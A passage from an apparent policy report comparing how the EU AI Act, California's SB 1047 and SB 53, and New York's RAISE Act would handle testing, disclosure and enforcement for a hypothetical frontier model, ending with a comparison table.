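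Under that chapter, companies must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and may go ahead with it only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable.

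As at Seoul, each company defines which risks are acceptable. The invented developer could again decide that helping with three difficult steps falls short of its limit. Under the European rules, however, officials receive the reasoning and can reject it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the invented developer could be fined up to $30 million.

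The Commission can use these powers only after it finds a problem, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For new models, though, the European law is the strongest of these laws in force on the four questions, because it requires developers to test and lets an official act on a bad result.

### How much the laws owe to American attention

The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the pause letter and the Senate hearings, and governments were already discussing general-purpose models when those events took place. American products influenced the Act more than American politics did, since ChatGPT made it hard for negotiators to leave such models out. The general alarm of 2023 may have strengthened support for testing duties, but France, Germany and Italy still opposed them at the end of that year.

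The connection with California is much clearer. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the federal executive order, and its definition of a large computing cluster matched the order's almost word for word. Wiener also drew on the voluntary commitments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies warning of risks up to human extinction.

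The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the EU's AI Act among the bill's inspirations, along with SB 1047 and the experts' report. California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, later appeared in the draft that Anthropic took to Congress. A federal testing law, if one passes, may therefore draw as much on the work of a California state senator as on the congressional hearings.

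The table shows how each law would apply to the invented model if tests showed that it could reliably help novices with three of the difficult steps in making a pathogen. SB 1047 is included for comparison.

| Law | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from this result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, before release | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The attorney general; the public sees redacted protocols and audit reports | No release if the risk is unreasonable; the developer decides first and a court may disagree |
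| California's SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | The developer, which must disclose any role for outsiders | The public, in summary | Whatever the framework provides; up to $1 million for breaking it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only as its own framework provides | The developer | The public, in summary | Whatever the framework provides; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
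| EU AI Act | Yes | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the Commission may also test | The EU's AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can order withdrawal and fine it up to $30 million |
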